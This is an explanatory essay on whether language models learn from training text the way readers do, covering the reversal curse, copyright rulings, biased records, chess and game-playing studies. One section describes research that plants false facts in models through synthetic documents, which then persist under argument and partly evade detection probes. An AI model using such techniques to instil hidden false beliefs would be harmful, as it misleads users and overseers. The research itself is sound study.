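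Later models do much better. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the source, and 74% when the question reversed it. Writing out intermediate steps cut this gap from 9 points to 2. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple choice. The model may generate likely names and then check each one in the direction it learned. That would explain both results, but nobody has shown that it happens.

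These results don't quite repeat the original experiment, because a fact on Wikipedia may appear elsewhere in the opposite order, while the fact about Daphne Barrington appeared in only one order. Training methods that remove the problem also may not give a model the kind of knowledge a reader has. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examined two such methods and found that the models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were still far apart. The models seemed to have stored two entries instead of one fact they could use in both directions.

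None of this applies in the same way to a sentence in the prompt. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) treats reversing a fact stated in the prompt as a separate problem from reversing one learned in training. This is another reason to say that models read their prompts but to be more careful about saying they have read their training data.

### If the record had named the wrong winner

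Researchers can train an existing model on many false documents and then examine its answers, though nobody can rerun a large model's pretraining on a body of text in which JOSS won Axelrod's tournament. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 24 false facts, one at a time. For each fact, another language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, from a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

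One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F. After training, the model used 450°F in code it wrote for a smart oven and allowed for the higher temperature when estimating bakeries' maintenance costs. For most of the facts, the model also kept the false belief through four turns of argument with a second model that pointed out contradictions. A model that had only been told to pretend did much worse when Slocum and colleagues asked it to examine its own reasoning, which suggests that the trained model wasn't just pretending.

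The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. It worked well for plausible false claims, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. A false contest result is usually plausible too, because the loser could have won, so a model would probably accept a false winner more easily than a false law of physics.

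Its internal state might not reveal the error, either. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on a smaller model to tell planted falsehoods from truths. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including three of the five about events from before the model's training data ended.

Sutradhar and Roger also compared their method with ordinary training on false documents, using 25 facts and models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Models trained on the documents again kept giving the false facts under pressure. Both studies used small or medium-sized open models, so they don't establish how the largest current ones would behave. However, Slocum and colleagues found that training on false documents worked at least as well on larger models, and still worked on models with knowledge of the technique.

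If the record had named JOSS, a model trained on it would very likely name JOSS. That is compatible with the model knowing that Tit for Tat won. You can know the time from a good clock, even though you would have been wrong if someone had set it an hour fast. Similarly, a historian knows that Rome lost at Cannae, though she would believe it had won if Polybius, Livy and every later writer had said so. The false documents in these experiments are as consistent with one another as those in a thoroughly forged library, which could fool any reader.

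The historian has an advantage when only some of the record is wrong, because she can check sources against each other. Suppose two sides were equally likely to win, and each source names the winner correctly 80% of the time. With one source, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the side it names. With three independent sources that agree, they are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. But if two of the three copied from the other, the odds are only 4 to 1. Much of a historian's work is finding out whether her sources are independent, for example by noticing that two chronicles share an unusual mistake. Even then, she can't correct a bias that all her sources share.

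During pretraining, training on each copy of a claim lowers the loss on the next copy, whether the writer saw the battle or copied a website. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models trained on conflicting claims favoured the more frequent claim or the claim from the source that looked more trustworthy.

A model does check claims in one sense, since implausible facts were harder to plant. Its other information counted against them, just as a historian's knowledge of Roman logistics would make her doubt an army of two million. This check gives little protection against a false claim about who won when either side might have. Slocum and colleagues even told the trained model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, but for most facts its belief fell only slightly. A historian who learned that someone had tampered with her library would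 probably suspend judgement until she could check other sources, though common sense wouldn't tell her who had won either.

To compare sources from memory, a model must also combine information from separate documents. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the diaries of invented people and asked them to recall everything one person had written. The models always did better when each person's entries formed a single training document than when each entry was a separate document. The models were small and older, and for some types the gap narrowed with scale.

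*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about obscure matters on which sources disagree. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so the study used a public collection of text to estimate how often each claim appeared in it. The study could therefore show how estimated exposure correlated with the models' answers, but not what any particular model had learned from which source.

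A model can work more like a historian if its prompt includes conflicting accounts of a contest, or if it can search for them, because it then has the sources to compare.

### How courts have treated the comparison

Judges have also had to consider whether training is like reading, because authors have sued AI companies for copying their books. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Courts consider, among other things, whether the copier used the work for a new purpose and whether the copying harms the market for the work.

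In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that using books to train Claude was fair use. He compared the models to a reader who wants to become a writer, and observed that nobody expects people to pay each time they recall a book or draw on it in their own writing. When the authors suing Anthropic complained that models would flood the market with competing works, he likened this to complaining about teaching schoolchildren to write. He did not excuse Anthropic for building a library of pirated copies, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

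Two days after that ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren in *Kadrey v. Meta*, on the grounds that teaching children to write does not enable one person to produce countless competing books with very little effort. Meta still won, because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence that its models harmed their sales. Chhabria also noted that a model, unlike a person, takes in a book by learning statistical patterns from it. This difference counted in Meta's favour because it helped to show that the company was using the books for a new purpose.

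The two judges disagreed mainly about markets. Chhabria's objection would also apply to a person who could read every novel in a library and write a thousand new ones overnight, although nobody would doubt that she could read. Alsup's ruling doesn't depend on whether Claude understands anything. A court can treat training like reading for copyright purposes without deciding whether a model learns facts as a reader does.

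Two European rulings from November 2025 dealt more directly with what a model stores. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because its weights did not store them. A week later, in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, since simple prompts could get ChatGPT to reproduce them. The systems and laws differed, so the rulings don't directly contradict each other. But even if the Munich court was right about the weights, containing a text isn't the same as knowing it, since a printed copy of Livy contains his history without knowing it.

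## Whether the written record contains the outcomes

A model that remembered every word of its training text would still lack whatever nobody wrote down. Maloo thinks this includes most of what makes a good negotiator or trader, because the underlying knowledge is in "outcomes that were never written down". That phrase could refer to the players' private information, the moves they considered but didn't make, and the failures that nobody published. The record may also contain advice that stopped working once opponents had read it.

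### Four gaps in the record

If everyone else folds in a hand of poker, the winner can keep her cards hidden, and a spectator's notes then won't show whether she was bluffing. Political histories can also lack private information. In 1962 the Soviet Union agreed to take its missiles out of Cuba, and for years the public accounts left out President Kennedy's private promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. People who read those accounts knew the outcome, but they credited it to American firmness alone when it had also taken a concession, so they were poorly placed to make conditional predictions.

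Even an honest and complete account of a contest doesn't show what would have happened if someone had made a different move. A union that accepts a 4% raise might have accepted 3%, but the minutes won't contain its answer to an offer it never received. Other texts sometimes supply this information. Chess commentators publish the lines that a player rejected, and the code for the entries in Axelrod's tournaments determines how they would respond to moves that no opponent tried.

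People also choose which contests to write about. A salesman's memoir will probably include more deals he closed than deals he lost. Axelrod's reports are unusual because they rank every entry, including the ones that did badly.

Advice can be correct when someone publishes it and fail later. Maloo's example is a trader who acts on a market signal. Other traders detect what she is doing, her profits shrink, and eventually someone fakes the signal to take her money. Similarly, the rule that would have won Axelrod's first tournament came only 24th in the second. General results are less vulnerable, since an opponent who has read that you play an equilibrium strategy still has no better reply to it.

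### A biased sample of bluffs

Even accurate reports can mislead a reader if people report failures less often than successes. Suppose negotiators make 1,000 bluffs and 300 succeed. People write up 20% of the successes but only 4% of the failures, perhaps because failing is embarrassing. The written record then contains 60 successes and 28 failures, so a reader would see bluffs succeed 68% of the time, when the true rate is 30%.

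| | All bluffs | Bluffs written up |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeded** | 300 | 60 |
| **Failed** | 700 | 28 |
| **Success rate** | 30% | 68% |

A reader who counts the reports will think that bluffing works more than twice as often as it does. Reading more won't correct this, because if there were ten times as many bluffs, reported in the same way, she would find 600 successes and 280 failures, which is still 68%. Comparing the reports won't help either, because none of them is wrong.

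Pretraining would push a model towards the same mistake. If each report ends by stating whether the bluff worked, the model's average penalty for predicting that ending is lowest, at about 0.63, when it gives success a probability of 68%. If it gave the true figure of 30%, the penalty would be about 0.93, and training would raise its estimate towards 68%.

To correct the figure, the reader needs to know how much more likely people are to write up a success than a failure. Here they are five times as likely (20% compared with 4%). The reports describe 60 successes and 28 failures. Dividing the 60 successes by five gives a ratio of 12 to 28, which corresponds to the true success rate of 30%. Knowing only that there were 1,000 bluffs isn't enough, because the same 88 reports could arise from almost any success rate.

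A model could learn this ratio, but only from something other than the reports, such as a survey that asked negotiators about all their bluffs or a company's complete files on a similar kind of deal. Most current chatbots can also explain that people underreport failure, which is a reason to lower the 68% but not enough to determine how far. The true rate would be about 52% if people were twice as likely to report a success as a failure, and about 10% if they were twenty times as likely.

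An experienced negotiator has a better source, because she remembers her own bluffs, including the ones she would never publish. If 9 of her last 30 worked, she has good reason to doubt the 68%, which implies about 20. This supports Maloo's view that experience teaches things that published text doesn't, but it doesn't show that those things can't be written down. If she logged all 30 bluffs and gave the log to a model, the model would have the same evidence about how often they work.

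### Records that do include the outcomes

Some contests, such as chess games, leave much better records than negotiations do. The score of a chess game lists every move and usually the result, and anyone who knows the rules can work out where every piece stood after each move. Neither player has hidden pieces. Online sites record games automatically, whether or not the loser would have wanted to publish them. The record mainly lacks what would have followed the moves that nobody made, and a chess program can work out much of that.

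Poker hand histories record the bets and who won the pot, but a history compiled by a spectator includes only the cards that players showed. A successful bluff makes the others fold, so the bluffer's cards stay hidden, while a bluff that someone calls is usually revealed. Counting only the visible bluffs would therefore make bluffing seem less successful than it is, which is the opposite of the bias in the negotiation example. A player's own histories don't have this problem for her own bluffs, and a program that runs the game can record everybody's cards.

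Trial transcripts contain some of what Maloo thinks litigators learn only from practice, such as how a witness reacted to a line of questioning. They leave out the questions a lawyer decided not to ask and what the jurors said to one another. They are also a selected sample of lawsuits, since most settle before trial, often on confidential terms.

Chess is therefore the best of the three for testing what a model can learn from a nearly complete record.

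### What models learned from chess games

In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model designed to follow written instructions, and people soon noticed that it could play chess. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, connected it to a chess site. For each move, he gave the model the game so far in standard notation, under a heading that named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, and played the move it wrote next. The model beat Carlini, a casual player, and made no illegal moves in several thousand. Many of those moves were in positions that had never appeared online, so it wasn't just copying games.

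The model also solved a very hard puzzle but failed an easy one that only required pushing a pawn. When Carlini began a game with a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move, the model answered with an equally bad king move, probably because opponents tend to reply that way. He concluded that the model was predicting what people would play rather than choosing moves that would win.

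Carlini then gave the model puzzle positions reached through legal but absurd sequences of moves. It did only half as well as when the same positions came from the real games. He suggested that the model might have treated the players as beginners and predicted beginners' moves, or that the strange moves might have made it lose track of the board.

Carlini couldn't look inside the model or examine its training data. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) had proposed training models on chess for this kind of research, because the exact position is always known and researchers can also ask about moves that nobody made. For *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Karvonen trained two small models on 16 million games from Lichess, a free chess site. The training data contained only the moves, given one character at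 a time, with no rules or explanations. The larger model, with 50 million weights, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, which Karvonen estimates at about 1300 Elo. Elo ratings measure strength by results, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%. In a sample of 100 games, each differed from every training game by the tenth move.

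Karvonen trained probes to identify what was on each of the 64 squares from the model's activations. They were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for probes on a model with random weights. He then tested whether the model used this information. In 5,000 positions, he found a piece the model was about to move and erased it from the model's internal board without changing the text of the game. Before the change, only 40.5% of the model's moves would have been legal on a board without that piece. Afterwards, 92% were.

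The model had also learned to estimate players' skill, which the game text never stated. A probe could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a model with random weights. A player's skill helps to predict their next moves. When Karvonen started games with 20 random moves, the model won 16.7% of them, but strengthening its internal signal for skilled players raised this to 43.2%. This supports Carlini's suggestion that strange moves lead a model to predict weak play.

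This result is relevant to private information because a record can omit a fact about the players and still contain enough evidence to infer it. A model might similarly infer from a negotiator's emails that she is short of time. But it can do this only if the hidden fact affected something in the record, which a good bluffer tries to prevent.

### Forcing a model to make an illegal move

A high rate of legal moves in ordinary games doesn't show that a model has learned the rules completely. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a model *sound* if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that leaves the game unfinished. A single illegal move shows that a model isn't sound, so they built an adversary to look for one. The adversary plays White and, on each turn, picks the legal move after which the model gives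 the highest probability to some illegal reply.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models, some on random games and some on games by people or chess programs, and none was sound. The models trained on the most games made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time in ordinary tests, but the adversary could force an illegal move in nearly every game against most of the 24. Against a model trained to predict the next token in 16 million Lichess games, the adversary succeeded in only about 39% of games, but in 86% when each side began with 30 random moves. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that the model had looked reliable because it tended to steer games towards familiar positions.

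The models may be unsound partly because game records leave out the moves that nobody made. In a collection of good games, a move can be missing because it is illegal or because it is terrible, and predicting the next token doesn't teach a model the difference. Balogh and Jelasity therefore trained half of their models to predict all the legal moves in each position instead of only the one that the player chose. Those models were also unsound, and many became very unreliable after move 150, where the longest games in their training data ended, although the rules don't change at that point.

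Balogh and Jelasity also doubt that models make much use of the boards that probes find. They tried to cause illegal moves by steering games towards positions that the probe would misread, but this worked poorly. When a model trained on a large dataset made an illegal move, the move was usually illegal on the probe's board too. In those cases the model's activations contained information that could have prevented the mistake, but the model didn't use it.

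This seems to conflict with Karvonen's finding that changing the model's internal board changes its moves. Both findings may be right, because the two studies examined different layers. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, by which point the model has nearly finished choosing its move. Karvonen's probes were most accurate about three-quarters of the way through the model, where the information may still affect the choice.

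### Marcus's argument from illegal moves

Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, argues that language models make illegal moves because they have no world model of chess. He defines a world model as a lasting, stable representation of some part of the world that the system can update. Ordinary chess software has one, because it stores which piece is on which square and updates this after every move. Marcus thinks language models instead copy common openings, then lose track of the position in the middle of the game, where most positions are new.

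In Marcus's main example, ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, then tried that kind of jump in a game. Marcus also asked Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist, to test o3, a newer OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Acher got o3 to make illegal moves within the first few moves and saw no progress at chess among general reasoning models.

The queen example is good evidence that a model can output a rule and still make a move that breaks it. It is weaker evidence that the model has no internal board, since Balogh and Jelasity's models often made illegal moves while a probe could recover the position correctly. Marcus considers the Othello result the only solid evidence of a full internal model, and writes that as far as he knows nobody has found one in a more complicated game. Karvonen had already reported one for chess, but in a model trained only on chess,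 and Marcus is mainly concerned with general chatbots.

Marcus could reply that his definition requires a world model to be stable, and that none of these is. Balogh and Jelasity's results support him on that definition. But the standard is demanding for a player who has only a list of moves. If you played chess without a board, by calling out moves, you would probably try an illegal one before long. People would think you had lost track of the position rather than that you had never had one in mind.

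### How well current models play

Marcus's examples involve models that developers have since replaced. chessbenchllm, an independent project, rates models on a scale close to Lichess's by having them play one another and chess programs of known strength. Each model receives the current position, the moves so far and its own earlier reasoning. It gets one retry after an illegal move, and a second illegal move loses the game. These are some of the ratings from mid-November 2026:

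| Player | Rating | Games | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium reasoning) | 2243 | 13 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high reasoning) | 1996 | 61 | 99.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 118 | 99.6% |
| o3 | 1334 | 27 | 99.2% |
| Program that moves at random | 400 | 2,003 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (no reasoning) | 103 | 20 | 93.1% |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 204 | 86.9% |

The chessbenchllm project estimates Gemini 4 Carbon's strength at about 2130 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, which would make it a strong club player. Its Lichess rating is based on only 13 games and could plausibly be anywhere from 2038 to 2449. The project also expects models to do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses.

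Marcus's complaint is still partly valid. GPT-6 Astra makes legal moves 99.5% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will attempt at least one illegal move in about 18% of games in which it makes 40 moves. Experienced human players rarely do this with the board in front of them. GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 without reasoning rank below a program that moves at random, probably because they lose so many games through illegal moves, though both can presumably explain the rules.

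Model size and general ability don't seem to explain these ratings well. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, from 2023, is still the highest-rated model that doesn't reason before it moves, ahead of many later models that are better at most other things. The mix of training data may matter more, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about it to tell.

Ratings also depend on how the test works. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) gave models no history of the game and had them use written commands to see the board, list the legal moves or make a move. In this format, o3 on its low reasoning setting reached only about 758 on a scale based on Chess.com ratings. Models without special training in reasoning won just 0.7% of their games against a random player. They lost 71.9% by repeatedly giving invalid commands or moves, or by running out of turns to choose a move, even though they could list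 the legal ones. Those losses may reflect trouble following the format more than ignorance of where the pieces are.

The strongest models' results are also poor evidence of what a model can learn from game records alone. These models reason at length before each move, and their developers may have trained them to play. Google DeepMind has some incentive to do so. It helps run a public chess ranking and, according to *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), cited its own models' lead there as a sign of rapid progress. Karvonen's models play much worse, but he knew they had trained only on the moves of other people's games.

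## Whether models act on what they can state

The chatbot that explained how a queen moves and then tried to jump one over a knight broke a rule it had just stated. Such a failure is easy to spot in chess because the move is illegal. But most bad play is legal, so checking whether a model follows its own advice usually means measuring how well it plays.

### Exploitability

Ask a chatbot how to play rock-paper-scissors, and it will probably tell you to pick each option at random a third of the time. This is good advice, since no opponent can profit against someone who follows it. But a model could give the advice and still favour rock. *Exploitability* measures the damage. It is how much a player loses, against the opponent best placed to beat it, compared with the value of the game. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the formula is:

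exploitability(σ) = *v* − min *u*(σ, τ), with the minimum taken over every opposing strategy τ

Here σ is the player's strategy, *u*(σ, τ) is its average score per round against τ, and *v* is the value of the game, the highest average a player can guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, *v* is 0.

Suppose a model recites "one third each" but plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. These are its average scores against three simple opponents:

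| Opponent always plays | Score if the model followed its advice | Score as it actually plays |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 |
| Paper | 0 | −0.25 |
| Scissors | 0 | +0.25 |

An opponent who always plays paper beats the model's rock in half the rounds and loses to its scissors in a quarter, so the model loses 0.25 a round on average. No other strategy does better against the model, so its exploitability is 0.25. The strategy the model states has an exploitability of 0.

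The order of the choices matters too. A player who cycled through rock, paper and scissors would use each a third of the time, but an opponent who noticed the cycle would win every round. A language model has a similar problem if it is set to give the same answer to the same prompt every time, because anyone who has seen its opening choice can beat it next time.

A strategy can have low exploitability and still win little. Playing rock, paper and scissors one third of the time each only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while a player who noticed the habit would win every round with paper. The formula also doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where both players can gain at once. Studies of how models play therefore use various measures, some of which don't involve an opponent.

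### Correct reasoning and the wrong button

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on a set of coloured buttons. Each button gave random rewards around its own fixed average, and a model had 50 presses to collect as much as it could. The task is useful here because it isn't a contest. The buttons don't react to the player, so a model can't fail by misjudging an opponent.

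The difficulty is deciding when to stop trying new buttons. A standard method, the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest:

score = average reward so far + α√(log *t* / *N*)

Here *t* is the number of presses so far, *N* is how often the player has pressed this button, and α sets the size of the bonus for rarely pressed buttons. Suppose the bonus is √(1/*N*). A button that has averaged 0.5 over four presses scores 1.0, and one that returned 0.3 on its only press scores 1.3, so UCB presses the second button although its average is lower. An unpressed button has an infinite score, so UCB presses every button once before it presses any button twice.

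Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B, which has 27 billion weights, to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and then act on them. They counted its reasoning as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, even when the numbers were slightly off. By this standard it was correct 87% of the time according to the main text, and 89% according to an appendix in Schmied and colleagues' 2026 version. The detailed breakdown adds up to about 90%:

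| What the model pressed | Reasoning correct | Reasoning wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The button with the highest score | 21.6% | 0.6% |
| The highest-scoring button among those already tried | 58.1% | 7.2% |
| Some other button | 10.6% | 2.0% |

When the model's reasoning was correct, it pressed the right button only about 24% of the time (21.6 out of 90.3). Schmied and colleagues call this the *knowing-doing gap*, a term they take from earlier work on models in games. They tried firmer instructions, including a hint that an infinite score is better than any other, and got similar results.

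The 24% may overstate how many different mistakes the model made. Because an untried button always has the highest score, a model that stops trying new buttons departs from UCB on every press from then on. In a related test with ten buttons, Gemma 2 27B tried six or seven on average and hardly any new ones after the first ten presses. A single, persistent failure to explore could therefore account for most of the gap.

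Another test by Schmied and colleagues supports this. When a program made sure that the model tried every button once at the start, Gemma 2 27B did almost as well as UCB. It could choose sensibly among buttons it had evidence about, and its main failure was not collecting that evidence. This failure did not always hurt its results. With 20 buttons, the two larger Gemma models lost less than UCB did over 50 presses, because trying every button uses up so many of them. Still, the instructions in the main test were to follow the algorithm, and the model had worked out what the algorithm required.

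The smallest model, with 2 billion weights, tended to repeat the actions in its prompt. When researchers filled the prompt with repeated presses of one button, it pressed that button again 96% of the time, even if another had given higher rewards. Gemma 2 27B did so only 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues suggest that the habit may come from pretraining. This seems plausible, because a record of someone pressing blue fifty times usually continues with another blue, and their prompts ended by asking what the model would "predict next". Carlini had a similar explanation for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's bad king move in chess.

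### What training on rewards changed

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, rewarding the reasoning and choices that led to higher payouts. They tested both models on buttons that had not appeared in this training. The share of the ten buttons that the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points. It also became less likely to copy a frequent choice, with such copying falling from 70% to 35% when the prompt contained at most ten repeats. A one-point bonus during training for each new button raised the share of buttons it tried from 50% to 70%.

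The effect on tic-tac-toe was larger. With 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the smallest model's average score rose from 0.15 to 0.75 against a random opponent. Against a strong search program, its average rose from −0.95, which is close to losing every game, to 0. The model did this well only when the prompt listed the legal moves.

The results are less clear for the 9-billion-weight model. The main text reports that training reduced its losses, but an appendix to Schmied and colleagues' 2026 version says the untrained model did better in the same comparison, perhaps because exploring increases losses early on. The results show that practice can make small models explore more and play better. But the 24% comes from Gemma 2 27B, which the researchers did not train this way, so we don't know how far practice would have closed the gap between that model's calculations and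 its choices.

Schmied and colleagues also trained models on written records of 32,000 runs in which UCB chose the buttons. These models did about as well as UCB itself, though they pressed no buttons during training. It made little difference whether the records included the calculations or only the choices. So the right kind of text can teach a model to carry out a strategy, not just describe it, at least in a task this simple. The web has plenty of explanations of UCB but probably few long records of anyone following it.

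### Hidden facts, statements and moves

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for a similar gap in games with hidden information. They compared what a model says about the hidden facts, what a probe can read from its activations, and how the model plays. They used three models with publicly available weights, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, and three games:

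- *Repeated matrix games*: two players choose A or B at the same time, for up to 30 rounds. The prompt gives the payoffs and past moves. The opponent picks A with a fixed probability, which the prompt leaves out.
- *A larger version of Kuhn poker*: each of three players gets one card from a deck of 20 and bets over up to three rounds. The highest card wins, unless its holder has folded.
- *The Chameleon*: three of four players know a secret word, and the fourth, the chameleon, has to hide that they don't. Each player gives a one-word clue, then they vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins by escaping the vote or by guessing the word.

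The probes read the activations just before the model chose its move. They were more accurate than the model's own statements in four of five comparisons: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of a matrix game, an opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The exception was the secret word, for which Sobotka and colleagues couldn't use an ordinary trained probe. They instead measured how closely the activations matched the model's representation of each possible word.

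Unlike the model, a probe is trained on many games with the right answers supplied, so it might compute the hidden fact itself instead of reading it from the model. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the raw information in the prompt. This predictor did no better than chance at identifying the equilibrium or which of two types the opponent was. The probes did well above chance on both, so the model must have computed some of the information they used. The predictor came close to the probe on the opponent's strategy, which isn't surprising, since how often someone has played A so far is a good estimate of how often they play it in general.

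This matters for the best-known result, which uses the opponent's strategy. Sobotka and colleagues calculated what each model would have earned in the matrix games if it had always made the best reply to the strategy that the probe read from its activations. If the probe puts the chance that the opponent plays A at *q*, the best reply is whichever action has the higher expected payoff:

expected payoff = *q* × (payoff if the opponent plays A) + (1 − *q*) × (payoff if the opponent plays B)

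Acting on this would have increased the model's payoff in about 95% of games. Llama's play closed 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play. Best replies to the decoded strategy would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

The 95% figure includes improvements of any size. Sobotka and colleagues compared the best reply with the model's probabilities for A and B, so a model that gave the better action a 90% probability would count as falling short. But they report the same conclusion when they use only the model's most probable action.

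A bigger problem is that many of these failures can't have much to do with the opponent. Because Sobotka and colleagues drew the payoffs at random, one action should earn more whatever the opponent does in about half the games. (The best reply to A is equally likely to be A or B, and so is the best reply to B, so the two are the same half the time.) In their example prompt, A gives 4.2 or 4.4 points and B gives 9.6 or 7.9, so you can choose B without knowing anything about the opponent. A model that often picks A in such a game has failed to compare four numbers in the prompt, which is a more basic failure than not acting on a belief about the opponent.

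Part of the explanation is a bias towards the letter A. When A was the best action, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%, but when B was best, B's probability was lower and varied widely. Llama still preferred A when Sobotka and colleagues listed B first. This bias has little to do with strategy, but a test that used only payoffs would have made it look like strategic incompetence.

They also altered the activations to test whether the decoded information influences play. In the matrix games, pushing a model towards a different view of its opponent moved its choices in the appropriate direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was close to chance. Writing the decoded information into the prompt changed the models' choices more but didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

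Models sometimes played well without decodable knowledge of their opponent. In one set of tests, Sobotka and colleagues told the models that the opponent was one of two types. Probes had the most trouble identifying the type when the two differed only in their payoffs, yet Llama made the best reply to the actual type 94% of the time in that version, more often than in the easier ones. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that Llama may have chosen directly from the past moves and the payoffs, without working out the type.

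The models also became worse at learning about opponents as games went on. In another test, one type of opponent played A 28% of the time and the other 63%. Each time the opponent plays A, the odds in favour of the second type should rise by a factor of 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. Llama's internal estimates changed by about the right amount in early rounds and by too little later. An opponent could exploit this by behaving well at first and changing later.

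### What "belief" means in these results

Sobotka and colleagues use the term "internal beliefs" for the information that the probes recover from the model, but they warn that these need not be beliefs in the sense used in philosophy of mind. They define an internal belief as the most accurate estimate of a hidden fact that a simple probe can read when the model chooses its move. The definition doesn't assume that the model uses the estimate.

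This definition makes a gap between belief and action less strange than it sounds. Interpretationists such as Dennett attribute beliefs in order to predict behaviour, so they might say that an estimate with little influence on what a model does was never one of its beliefs. The finding would then be that models contain useful information they don't use. This argument is harder to make about estimates that the models state. Sobotka and colleagues found that the models would also have earned higher payoffs by playing best replies to these stated estimates.

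Most of these tests used models after post-training, which may have included some games. Sobotka and colleagues repeated the matrix-game probing tests on base versions of two smaller Qwen3 models. In most cases, probes again recovered more than the models stated. So pretraining alone can enable a model to infer something about an opponent from the moves in its prompt. These tests didn't measure how well the base models played.

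Sobotka and colleagues could test only the statements and moves of newer commercial models, because outsiders can't see these models' activations. They used GPT-5.4 mini, which answered immediately, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote out their reasoning first. Reasoning made the stated estimates much more accurate and removed most of the bias towards particular letters. The models still adjusted less well to new evidence in later rounds, but this decline was slower in the models that reasoned.

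The payoff comparison covers only GPT-5.4 mini. Best replies to its own stated estimates would have raised its payoff in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three. Both figures are much lower than the 95% for the older models, although that figure is based on decoded estimates, not stated ones. The gap between a model's estimates and its actions evidently varies between models. It has nearly closed in two-action games for GPT-5.4 mini, a small commercial model, and may have closed further in stronger models.

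### Opponents who adapt

The buttons did not react to the models, and the opponent in the matrix games never changed strategy. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in prisoner's dilemma tournaments against one another and against classic programs such as Tit for Tat. Successful strategies gained more copies in the next round, and the chance that a match would end after each move differed between tournaments.

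The best way to play against Tit for Tat depends on how long the match is likely to last. With Axelrod's points and a 75% chance of ending after each move, always cooperating earns an average of 4 points a match, and always defecting earns about 5.3. If the chance of ending is only 10%, the averages are 30 and 14. A model that had learned only that Tit for Tat won in 1980 would have no basis for playing differently in the two cases.

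Payne and Alloui-Cros found that the models competed well with the classic programs and had different styles. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile tournaments, where they did badly as a result. Anthropic's Claude was the quickest to forgive. The models also explained their choices in writing, and many of these explanations discussed how long the match might last and what the opponent was likely to do.

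The models' training data almost certainly included Axelrod's results, and their developers could also have trained them on the game itself. Each model could also see its opponent's earlier moves. The tournaments are therefore good evidence that these models could play the game, but not that they learned to play it from reading. It is also unclear why the OpenAI models lost. They may have misjudged their opponents, or post-training may have inclined them to cooperate even when they could have explained why cooperating was the worse choice.

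Poker and Werewolf, which Google DeepMind added to its Game Arena in February 2026, put more weight on private information. In the party game Werewolf, a few players are secretly on the werewolves' team, and the villagers try to identify them through discussion and votes. According to Kelly's announcement, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Werewolf ranking and could detect when players' votes didn't fit their public claims. Maloo thinks language models are bad at this sort of inference, which involves not taking a statement at face value.

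But the opponents were other models, and a ranking doesn't measure exploitability. A poker player who never bluffs can do well at a table where everyone calls too often, but an opponent who knew the player never bluffed would fold whenever that player bet. A developer can also easily give a model practice in both games by having copies of it play one another and rewarding the winners. Google has the same incentive to train models for these games as for chess.

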